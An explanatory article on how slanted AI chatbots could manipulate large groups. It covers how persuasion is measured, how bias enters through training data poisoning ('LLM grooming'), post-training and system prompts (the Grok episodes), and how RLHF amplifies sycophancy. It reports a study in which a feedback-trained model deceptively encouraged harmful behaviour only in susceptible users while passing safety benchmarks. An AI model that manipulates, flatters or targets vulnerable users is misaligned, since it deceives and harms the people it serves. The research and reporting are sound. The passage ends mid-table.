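# How biased AI systems could manipulate large groups by exploiting their beliefs

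## What the claim says and how influence is measured

Researchers and European regulators both list the manipulation of large groups by biased AI systems as a risk. The concern is that a system that leans toward one side of a question could shift what many people think or do, most easily where the lean matches what they already believe. Much of the recent work is about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train the model further to shape how it behaves and answers, a stage called post-training. The company that operates a chatbot can also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. If the resulting system systematically favours one side of a question, it has a slant, or embedded bias, whether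 or not anyone intended it.

### The catalogue entry

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risks from general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a broad range of tasks. Its two-sentence entry on "Systemic large-scale manipulation" states that AI systems with systemic biases "can manipulate large population segments", particularly when the biases fit the group's beliefs or behaviour. A population segment is a large group whose members share a belief, identity or habit, such as a party's voters. The entry adds that such manipulation can deepen social divisions when someone weaponises it at scale, or cause disruptions as large as a city-wide blackout.

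In those two sentences, Gipiškis and colleagues cite a source only for the blackout. That source, *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020), describes a hypothetical attacker who sends fake discount notices to electricity customers and doesn't need a biased AI system to do it. Gipiškis and colleagues cite nothing for the first sentence, which is about bias and group belief.

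The entry raises a possibility without estimating how likely or severe it is. The catalogue is a checklist for safety engineers, for whom the worst mistake is to overlook something. It defines a "risk source" as anything that has the potential, alone or in combination, to give rise to risk, and "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It does not present all the risks as equally likely or severe, and it leaves that judgement to whoever uses the list.

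But they also placed the text in the public domain so that people could paste it into standards and codes of practice, where readers can easily take a sentence written to prompt further checking as a finding. PromptRiskDB, an online risk database, has already added an interpretation. Its page *Systemic large-scale manipulation* reprints the entry word for word, labels the cause "human" and "intentional", and files the entry under malicious actors. The word "weaponized" in the entry's second sentence suggests that reading, but the first sentence doesn't mention a malicious actor.

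### Five links and three routes

For the claim to hold in full, five things have to be true together:

1. An AI system has a slant.
2. The slant fits the beliefs or habits of some population segment.
3. Contact with the system moves members of that segment.
4. The system reaches a large number of them on the subject in question.
5. The individual changes add up to harm, such as a more divided society or many people acting the same way at once.

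Evidence for one link provides little support for the next, and sometimes one link can make another less likely to hold. A congruent slant (one that agrees with people's existing views) may win their trust but barely change their opinions, because they already hold those views. Similarly, a chatbot that keeps raising a political subject nobody asked about will reach more people with it, but more of them will notice and perhaps stop using it.

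A system can also fit a group without having any fixed slant. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular version of this definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described answers that align with user beliefs over truthful ones. Researchers use the word loosely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) cites two researchers who replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between drafts a couple of months apart. The same paper connects sycophancy with post-training that rewards models for winning human approval. Because a sycophantic system agrees with each group in turn, it satisfies the second link with almost every group but does not push the population in any one direction.

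The source of the slant also matters, because it determines who is responsible and how it could be remedied. First, an operator may slant a system on purpose, through post-training or the system prompt. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) opens with the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Whatever the cause, that episode was blatant, and a chatbot that merely favoured some sources or arguments over others would be much harder to catch.

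An outsider exploits a bias the system already has, without controlling the system. They might notice that a model writes arguments for one side of an issue more readily than the other, and use it to mass-produce messages for people who lean that way.

A slant can also be unintended. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models this case mathematically. Suppose a population's preferences have mean $\mu_p$ and an AI assistant's default has mean $\mu_A$. Working with the assistant pulls many users' output toward that default. If $\mu_A \neq \mu_p$, the pull has a direction, and the training choices of a few developers shift output across the system's users even though no one in the model is trying to manipulate them. A small slant does users little harm on average, because near $\mu_A = \mu_p$ the harm grows roughly with the square of the gap. Some users benefit and others lose,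 since the slant moves the default closer to some users' preferences and further from others'. The result is theoretical, and it covers what people produce with an AI system but not whether their opinions change.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is a broader term than manipulation and includes open argument. The definition of manipulation is disputed, and whether unintended influence counts depends on the definition used.

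*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers an influential definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert when people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to work out what was affecting them. Rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and coercion, which removes options until only one makes sense, are not manipulation because both happen in the open. Deception is a kind of manipulation that works by planting a false belief.

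The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises a difficulty for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually attempts at hidden influence that failed to stay hidden. This reply fits some guilt trips, but it fits poorly when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone, because the teenager's purpose is clear to everyone involved.

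The word "intentionally" is harder to apply to AI systems. An algorithm might try out many versions of an app's interface and keep whichever ones raise some target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. It may well settle on tricks that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intent, while others keep it and accept that the algorithm does not manipulate. Others say that it manipulates in a looser sense, or blame the designers for taking too little care over how their product influences people. Blaming the designers seems the most useful option for slanted chatbots, because it makes someone answerable for a slant that nobody planned.

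*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four parts that a researcher might look for separately: whether training rewards the system for changing people, whether the system acts on that incentive systematically, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. None is easy to measure. Asking users whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared without the system, and people change their minds for all sorts of reasons, many of them good.

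Manipulation can be defined broadly enough to cover all of these cases as influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its purpose or bypassing their judgement. This still leaves a hard case, which may be the usual one for slanted chatbots. Suppose a chatbot gives only accurate, relevant arguments, but nearly all of them support one side. The user can check each argument but can't see how they were selected. This is manipulation if the operator quietly arranged it to win converts, but many philosophers would hesitate to use the word if careless training had produced the same text.

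One way around this problem is to measure the means and the results separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes process harm, the damage done by bypassing someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person's beliefs or behaviour change in ways that harm them. As a proxy for process harm, the researchers counted how often a model used manipulative cues. For outcome harm, they measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, the number of cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. They called the second measure "persuasive" efficacy because it counts every change, whether a fair argument or a trick produced it. Nearly all figures in this field likewise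 measure change and give little indication of whether the means were fair.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the framework the DeepMind study builds on, notes that certain manipulative strategies work better on certain groups, and suggests that peer pressure may work better on young people. Such a strategy depends on a weakness the group shares, whereas the catalogue entry refers to shared beliefs or behaviour.

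Regulators define manipulation differently again. The European definition of harmful manipulation, quoted in the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". It includes "targeting" a large part of the public or a few people who make important decisions, by persuasion as well as deception. The words "strategic" and "targeting" fit a deliberate operator or an outsider, but they poorly describe an accidental slant.

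### Reading a persuasion experiment

Most evidence on the third link, whether contact with a system influences people, comes from experiments with a similar design. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, participants rated how far they agreed with statements on British politics, talked with a language model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statements again. Comparing the ratings before and after is not enough, because people's ratings also change when they hear the news or simply answer differently the second time. Researchers therefore also need a control group that has no persuasive conversation, and they must assign participants at random so that the groups are alike on average in everything else. In the careful design of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), control participants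 used the same chat interface but discussed neutral subjects such as recycling or antibiotics, which rules out the possibility that chatting with a machine produces the effect by itself. That study measured whether people would sign real petitions as well as what opinions they held.

An invented example shows how the numbers work. A thousand people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the group that talked with the persuasive chatbot averages 58 and the control group 51. The persuaded group rose by 8, but the controls rose by 1 without any persuasion, so the effect is

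$$58 - 51 = 7 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 28 points, a 7-point effect is 7/28, or 0.25 standard deviations.

Now suppose that only 60 of every 100 people assigned to the chatbot open the conversation, and that the rest end up at 51 like the controls. The average for everyone assigned is $0.6 \times 58 + 0.4 \times 51 = 55.2$, and the effect falls to 4.2 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect over everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. It includes them because people who open a political conversation probably care more about politics than those who do not, so comparing only the people who opened it with the whole control group would mix the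 chatbot's effect with that existing difference. The intent-to-treat effect is also closer to what the catalogue claim is about, because it combines how far people move with how many the system reaches. An experiment that pays everyone to have the conversation measures only how far people move.

The same effect can look larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. In one part of their experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly against each participant's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Such a scale has four steps from end to end, so this is about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But when they treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote and counted neutral answers as no, the shift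 was 21 percentage points. This larger figure counts people whose answers changed sides, and a modest average shift can change many people's votes if their views were already close to the dividing point. "Percentage points" can therefore refer to either a distance on a scale of agreement or a share of voters, and the two kinds of figure can't be compared directly.

The control group's material matters just as much. In the DeepMind experiments, the control group read information cards that the researchers had chosen to favour one side, as the chatbot did. The results therefore show what a conversation adds to slanted reading. An effect of the same size measured against a chat about an unrelated topic, such as recycling, would be a weaker finding because it would include the effect of the slanted information itself.

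An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, which matters most for the fifth link. If a system moves half its users five points one way and the other half five points the other way, the average change is zero, even though the two halves are now ten points further apart. Velez and colleagues avoided this cancellation by counting a change as positive when it went in the direction the chatbot was arguing. That shows how far people moved, but a claim about social division also requires measuring the distance between groups before and after.

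## How a slant gets into an AI system

A chatbot's answers depend on the text its model learned from, its post-training, the operator's system prompt and, increasingly, the web pages it looks up. Different people control each of these, and some have no connection to the company that built the system.

### Training text

Developers collect most of their training text from the web. They choose what to filter out, but they can only collect what others have published. A government that controls its country's press therefore has some influence over models it had no part in building.

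Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), which reports six linked studies, most of them about China. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages matching material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

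To test whether state-coordinated articles change a model's answers, researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on such articles. After training on as few as 6,400 of them, the model answered Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics more favourably to the government than the original model did nearly 80% of the time. Its answers in other languages also shifted, most of all in languages with a similar script.

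Companies rarely disclose what they train commercial models on, so the researchers had to compare the models' answers in different languages. Nine people who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese-language version more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. In an article for Good Authority, the researchers accept that none of their studies could prove the claim alone. The further-training experiment comes closest to showing a cause, although it used an old model and a higher concentration of the material than ordinary training would. When one of the researchers repeated the audits on current models, all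 of them still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English.

A government can slant a language model without intending to, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, apparently targets models deliberately. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

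The evidence that it works through training is thin so far. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, tracks the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of its billions of pages. The lab then gave a large Meta model the opening sentences of known propaganda articles to see if it would continue them. The model reproduced one article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The archive's pages from a Chinese network were mostly empty, because that network's sites load their text with a script that the archive's crawler doesn't run.

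DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. Its tests support only the narrower claim that propaganda reaches a common source of training text and that a model sometimes memorises it. The Meta model's training text ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether any model had absorbed them. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence also may not draw on that article when it answers ordinary questions. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but those documents trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing how a model describes a war that thousands of other documents cover is probably much harder.

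Developers can filter such text out. The TildeOpen developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because most such text comes from a country that restricts what people may publish. Users of the finished model cannot easily see these choices or distinguish them from filtering done for worse reasons.

### Post-training and the people who rate answers

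In post-training, raters typically compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. The developer hires the raters and writes their guidelines. A slant can come from the raters' views, from the guidelines, or from a preference for a tone that happens to be more common on one side of politics.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which models leaned conservative before post-training and shifted left after it. That suggests post-training matters, but doesn't show which part of it does. Outsiders usually see only the finished model, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers still find it hard to separate the effects of training text, post-training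 and the tests themselves.

A developer's intentions don't reliably predict a model's slant. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four open models that different developers adapted from a common base for different language communities. When asked in Russian about contested claims, such as the denial of atrocities at Bucha, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, while the one adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most firmly. The mix of text and languages used to adapt each model affected its answers more than the community the model was meant for.

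Anyone who can run an open model on their own computers can also change its slant without retraining it. Gurgurov and colleagues shifted a model's political answers in five languages by altering some of its internal numerical values while it was answering. Users of the resulting chatbot would see no sign of the change.

### The system prompt and the Grok episode

Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and can affect every user at once. In May 2025, a change of this kind led Grok to make unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to an Associated Press account in Newsday (2025), Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial and discussed attacks on white farmers. Its replies to different people made nearly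 identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the answer in by hand and that a mistake had made it appear far too often.

xAI's explanation, nearly two days after the change, was that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this violated its policies and, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports, that the change had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did not name the employee. Musk had been making similar claims about South Africa himself, but the resemblance doesn't show that he ordered the change.

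It was the second such incident in three months. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that in February Grok briefly withheld answers saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and that xAI blamed an employee then too. Yet Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok often contradicted Musk, for instance on immigration and transgender issues, so an owner's opinions evidently don't pass into a chatbot by themselves.

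Publishing the prompts, as xAI promised to do, helps only if the published version is the one in use. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed only two of the seven developers it covered, Anthropic and xAI, as publishing their prompts. That month Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand.

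The effect of a short instruction also varies by model. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) told models in system prompts to act as left-wing or right-wing political consultants, then asked them yes-or-no questions. Most models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers. Two small versions of GPT-5 changed many of theirs, so the resistance of older models is weak evidence that newer ones will resist.

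### The sources a chatbot cites

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a slant from the pages it finds. The developer and the search engine influence which pages it finds, but anyone can publish a page hoping that a chatbot will use it. Users can see the citation but usually can't see who paid for the page.

In September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote in Politico magazine about partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their findings. The analysts chose 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

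ChatGPT cited the partisan sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). With so few answers per chatbot, the ranking is rough. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, which the analysts think may have more to do with how often the left-leaning sites publish than with any bias in the chatbots. If so, the lean could reverse whenever right-leaning sites published more. NewsGuard built its questions from the sites' own coverage, so the overall rate of nearly half does not apply to election questions in general. NewsGuard also sells reliability labels for news sources, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

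A month later the American broadcaster NPR found a similar operation promoting individual candidates. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes asking ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT ranked the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The *Beacon* was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive race, and ChatGPT cited the network in about half of NPR's test answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so developers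 can limit this problem.

Foreign propaganda has had less success by this route. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in a Harvard journal on misinformation, criticises that report for using obscure prompts, withholding the full list, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. In the paper's own test, four chatbots answered 13 questions several times each, in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. NewsGuard defends its leading questions as a test of the conditions that bad actors exploit, and says results change as new reporting appears.

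By the summer of 2026 the two approaches had moved closer together. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a falsehood less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

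The most likely reason for the difference between Kyiv and Kalamazoo is what the Harvard paper calls a data void, a subject that good sources barely cover. All six chatbots correctly denied that Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries, an event that many reporters had covered. Far fewer people write about one House candidate's plan for the cost of living, so a site with 16 stories can supply much of what there is to find, which makes local politics an easier target than a major war. Almost all the Pravda citations in the Harvard study came from questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

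DFRLab considers this route the easier one to defend, since a developer can block a bad site without retraining the model. However, in *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had people label search results in several languages for Russian propaganda and found that a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported it, because mainstream outlets also carry such content.

### How large the lean is, and which way it goes

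Researchers usually measure a model's political slant by giving it a questionnaire written for people. A popular choice is the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the test to seven open models in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instruction around each statement. Larger models scored further towards the libertarian left, and answers in English were among the furthest in that direction. In one of the larger models, answers differed significantly on the social scale between 53 of the 91 pairs of languages. Answers in Turkish, Polish, Slovenian and Persian often did not follow the general shift to the left.

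Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a voter's answers to 38 statements with those of the political parties. A matching answer scores 1, a neutral answer against a yes or a no scores ½, and opposite answers score 0. The average is the model's alignment with that party. The researchers then divided an imaginary parliament among five parties in proportion to those alignments, giving each party $n_i$ seats and a position $p_i$ from −1 for the leftmost to +1 for the rightmost, in equal steps. The model's lean is the average position of the seats:

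$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i p_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

An invented model whose alignments with the parties, from left to right, are 70%, 65%, 65%, 50% and 40% would score $(-70 - 32.5 + 0 + 25 + 40)/290$, or about −0.13, a lean of 13% to the left. The real models all leaned left, by an average of 9% for the smallest, 14% for the middle group and 22% for the largest. These numbers look small partly because of the method. Even a model that gave all the same answers as the leftmost party would agree with the other parties on many statements, so those parties would also get seats and pull its score toward zero. The scores are useful for comparing models with each other, but they don't show where a voter with the same opinions would stand.

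Exler and colleagues found no clear effect of a model's country of origin, but they compared only one American model with one Chinese model, and the American one, S1, is a further-trained version of a Chinese model, Qwen. A difference by country of origin did appear on questions closer to a government's interests. For *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked nine models about 24 disputes. DeepSeek, from China, backed the Chinese government on all five questions about China, including Xinjiang and the South China Sea, where the other eight models opposed it. When two countries with different languages were in dispute, models also tended to favour the one whose language the question was in.

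A model can take a firm position without being slanted. All nine models agreed that women should have the same rights as men, and few people would want a chatbot to give the opposing view equal weight. A firm answer on whether China violates human rights in Xinjiang may reflect evidence. The questionnaires record a model's positions but don't establish how an unslanted model would answer.

### Why researchers distrust the questionnaires

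The results also depend on how the researcher asks. Only 118 of 216 stances stayed the same when Alali and colleagues asked in different ways. Bianchi and colleagues reversed their questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, and most models' answers shifted in ways that political views could not explain. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires and that the models were partly responding to the format.

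Multiple-choice tests pose a further problem. People rarely ask a chatbot to choose one of four options when they ask about taxes, and a model forced to choose may show a preference that would not appear in its normal answers. Gurgurov and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which two models' free answers were more right-leaning and libertarian than their multiple-choice ones. Refusals also distort scores. In Gurgurov and colleagues' own study, the smaller Llama model gave no usable answer to about 29% of the statements in Russian, against 0.5% in English, so part of a gap between languages may come from which statements the model skipped.

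These objections weaken any claim that a model has one fixed ideology, so Bernardelle and colleagues treat the scores as products of the interaction between model and question. Even so, *IssueBench*, a test they cite, found persistent biases when models helped with realistic writing tasks, though the biases differed from issue to issue. A model's answers can also change with the information it has about the user, which a standard questionnaire leaves out.

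Another approach is to ask readers whether answers seem slanted. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed answers from 24 models to about 10,000 Americans. On 18 of 30 political questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Because both parties saw a lean in the same direction, partisan suspicion alone doesn't explain the result. Readers can still miss slant that comes from what an answer leaves out.

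Developers' own figures are much more favourable. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so a figure for all answers is a poor measure of how often the political ones lean. A month later Anthropic published a test that gave models matching requests from opposing political sides, such as to write an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Another model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5 89%. In both cases the developer chose the topics, the definition of bias and the grader. Bernardelle and colleagues note a more general criticism, that measures of bias often contain value judgements. One such judgement is that opposing sides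 should be treated equally, which can mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side.

Outside critics have produced much higher figures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI had experts judge answers from four leading chatbots, and that those about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". A factual error was enough to fail, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained one. The 90% therefore includes ordinary mistakes and poor sourcing as well as slant, while OpenAI's 0.01% is based on recipes and computer code as well as political answers. Neither figure measures the share of political answers that favour one side.

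## How a system's slant comes to match its users' beliefs

A system with a fixed slant can match the beliefs of only some of its users. Most of the models in the last section, for example, leaned left. AI systems can match several opposed groups at once only if one system answers different people differently, or if people use different systems whose slants match their own. Training on human approval encourages a system to agree with whoever is asking, and it can infer that person's beliefs from cues in the question or a memory of earlier chats. Whether different systems come to match different groups depends on which chatbots people choose and whether companies then train each chatbot on its own users' reactions.

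The evidence is uneven. Researchers have observed ChatGPT's memory feature changing the slant of its answers in real people's accounts. Commercial models also respond to political cues, but the main tests used invented users and were not run in the consumer apps. Training has made at least one publicly released model too agreeable, in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew. In experiments, people choose chatbots partly along party lines, but researchers have shown those choices making systems diverge only in small open models and a computer simulation. Training that singles out susceptible users has also been shown only with simulated users.

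### From approval to agreement

Sycophancy can start with a mild preference among the people who rate a model's answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined existing ratings and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Raters sometimes even preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

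Developers rarely have enough raters to judge every answer a model produces in training, so they use the comparisons to build a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' preferences and gives each answer a score $r$. A common version assumes that the chance of answer $y$ beating answer $y'$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

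Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 60% of pairs. A reward model fitted to these choices gives the agreeing answer a small bonus of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, although nobody decided to add one.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to agreement. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training.) In the ideal case, the probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes

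$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this training and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards a high score. If all agreeing answers earn the same 0.41 bonus, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that originally agreed with a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 66% at $\beta = 5$ and 94% at $\beta = 10$. The raters' preference was only 60 to 40, but the model ends up agreeing almost always.

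The formula applies to any behaviour that earns a higher score, so it covers agreement with political opinions as well as with factual errors. Under the formula, training amplifies what the model already does, so a model that initially agreed with a claim only 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time at $\beta = 5$. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost no agreement to amplify in a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks. Few models are that confident about political disputes, where rewording a question often changes the answer. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and training on those rewards changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

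*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. It compared 13 versions of open models from five families, from the first stage of training to release. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, while every post-trained model sometimes did. But when the user suggested an alternative, most post-trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as ones they were less sure of, which is evidence against the idea that confidence makes a model less likely to give in.

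The best-known case of sycophancy in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the update as so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that blames such lapses on giving short-term signs of approval too much weight in post-training. The episode shows that training on approval can make a public model less reliable, though flattering everyone differs from taking each group's side in politics. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* objects that researchers seldom ask people whether an answer strikes them as sycophantic, so most laboratory work doesn't show whether users would see it that way.

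### Training on users' own reactions

A model normally gets no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves before they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Companies have good reasons to train on those clicks, which are free and measure customer satisfaction, but this training can teach a model to treat users differently based on what they reveal.

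In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small Meta model, which already had safety training, on conversations that its users had liked or disliked. Other language models played the users. In one setting, the users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model often agreed with them from the start, and agreed more often as training continued, until it strongly endorsed even extreme views.

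In another setting the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug abuse or violence. When all of them rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to give it. Many real clients would not reward it, so the researchers then made only a small share of users susceptible and gave them backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because the backgrounds distinguished the two kinds of user, the model could win the susceptible users' approval without losing anyone else's. The result held even when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

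Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original. Adding general safety examples to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

These users were simulated, and the ones the model singled out shared a personal weakness, not a political belief. In the political setting every user rewarded agreement, so the study didn't test whether a model would single out one party's supporters. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026). They trained three open models on equal amounts of simulated Democratic and Republican feedback, with each user's party stated. Afterwards, Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19%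 to 24% of new questions. A small Qwen model did so on only 3% to 4%, and the results for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS varied with the question format. The researchers trained each model only once, so the differences between models are uncertain. Neither study shows a commercial chatbot learning such behaviour from its customers.

### Cues in the question

People often signal their politics without naming a party. Someone who asks about "illegal immigrants" probably holds different views from someone who asks about "undocumented migrants", and a model that has learned to agree with users can slant its answers to match.

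Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, built a test called POLI-SHIFT to measure this effect, which they call ideological mimicry. They ran it on seven open and three closed models, using ten disputed topics from the United States, Britain and Australia. Not every topic applied in every country, so there were 23 combinations of topic and country. The baseline questions came from national election surveys. The researchers changed the wording, added a political assumption, or kept the survey question and supplied a short biography of the user. They scored each answer on a five-point scale.

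| What the researchers varied | Example | Average gap between opposing versions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms | "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants" | 0.74 |
| Assumption in the question | immigration helps the economy, or strains public services | 1.14 |
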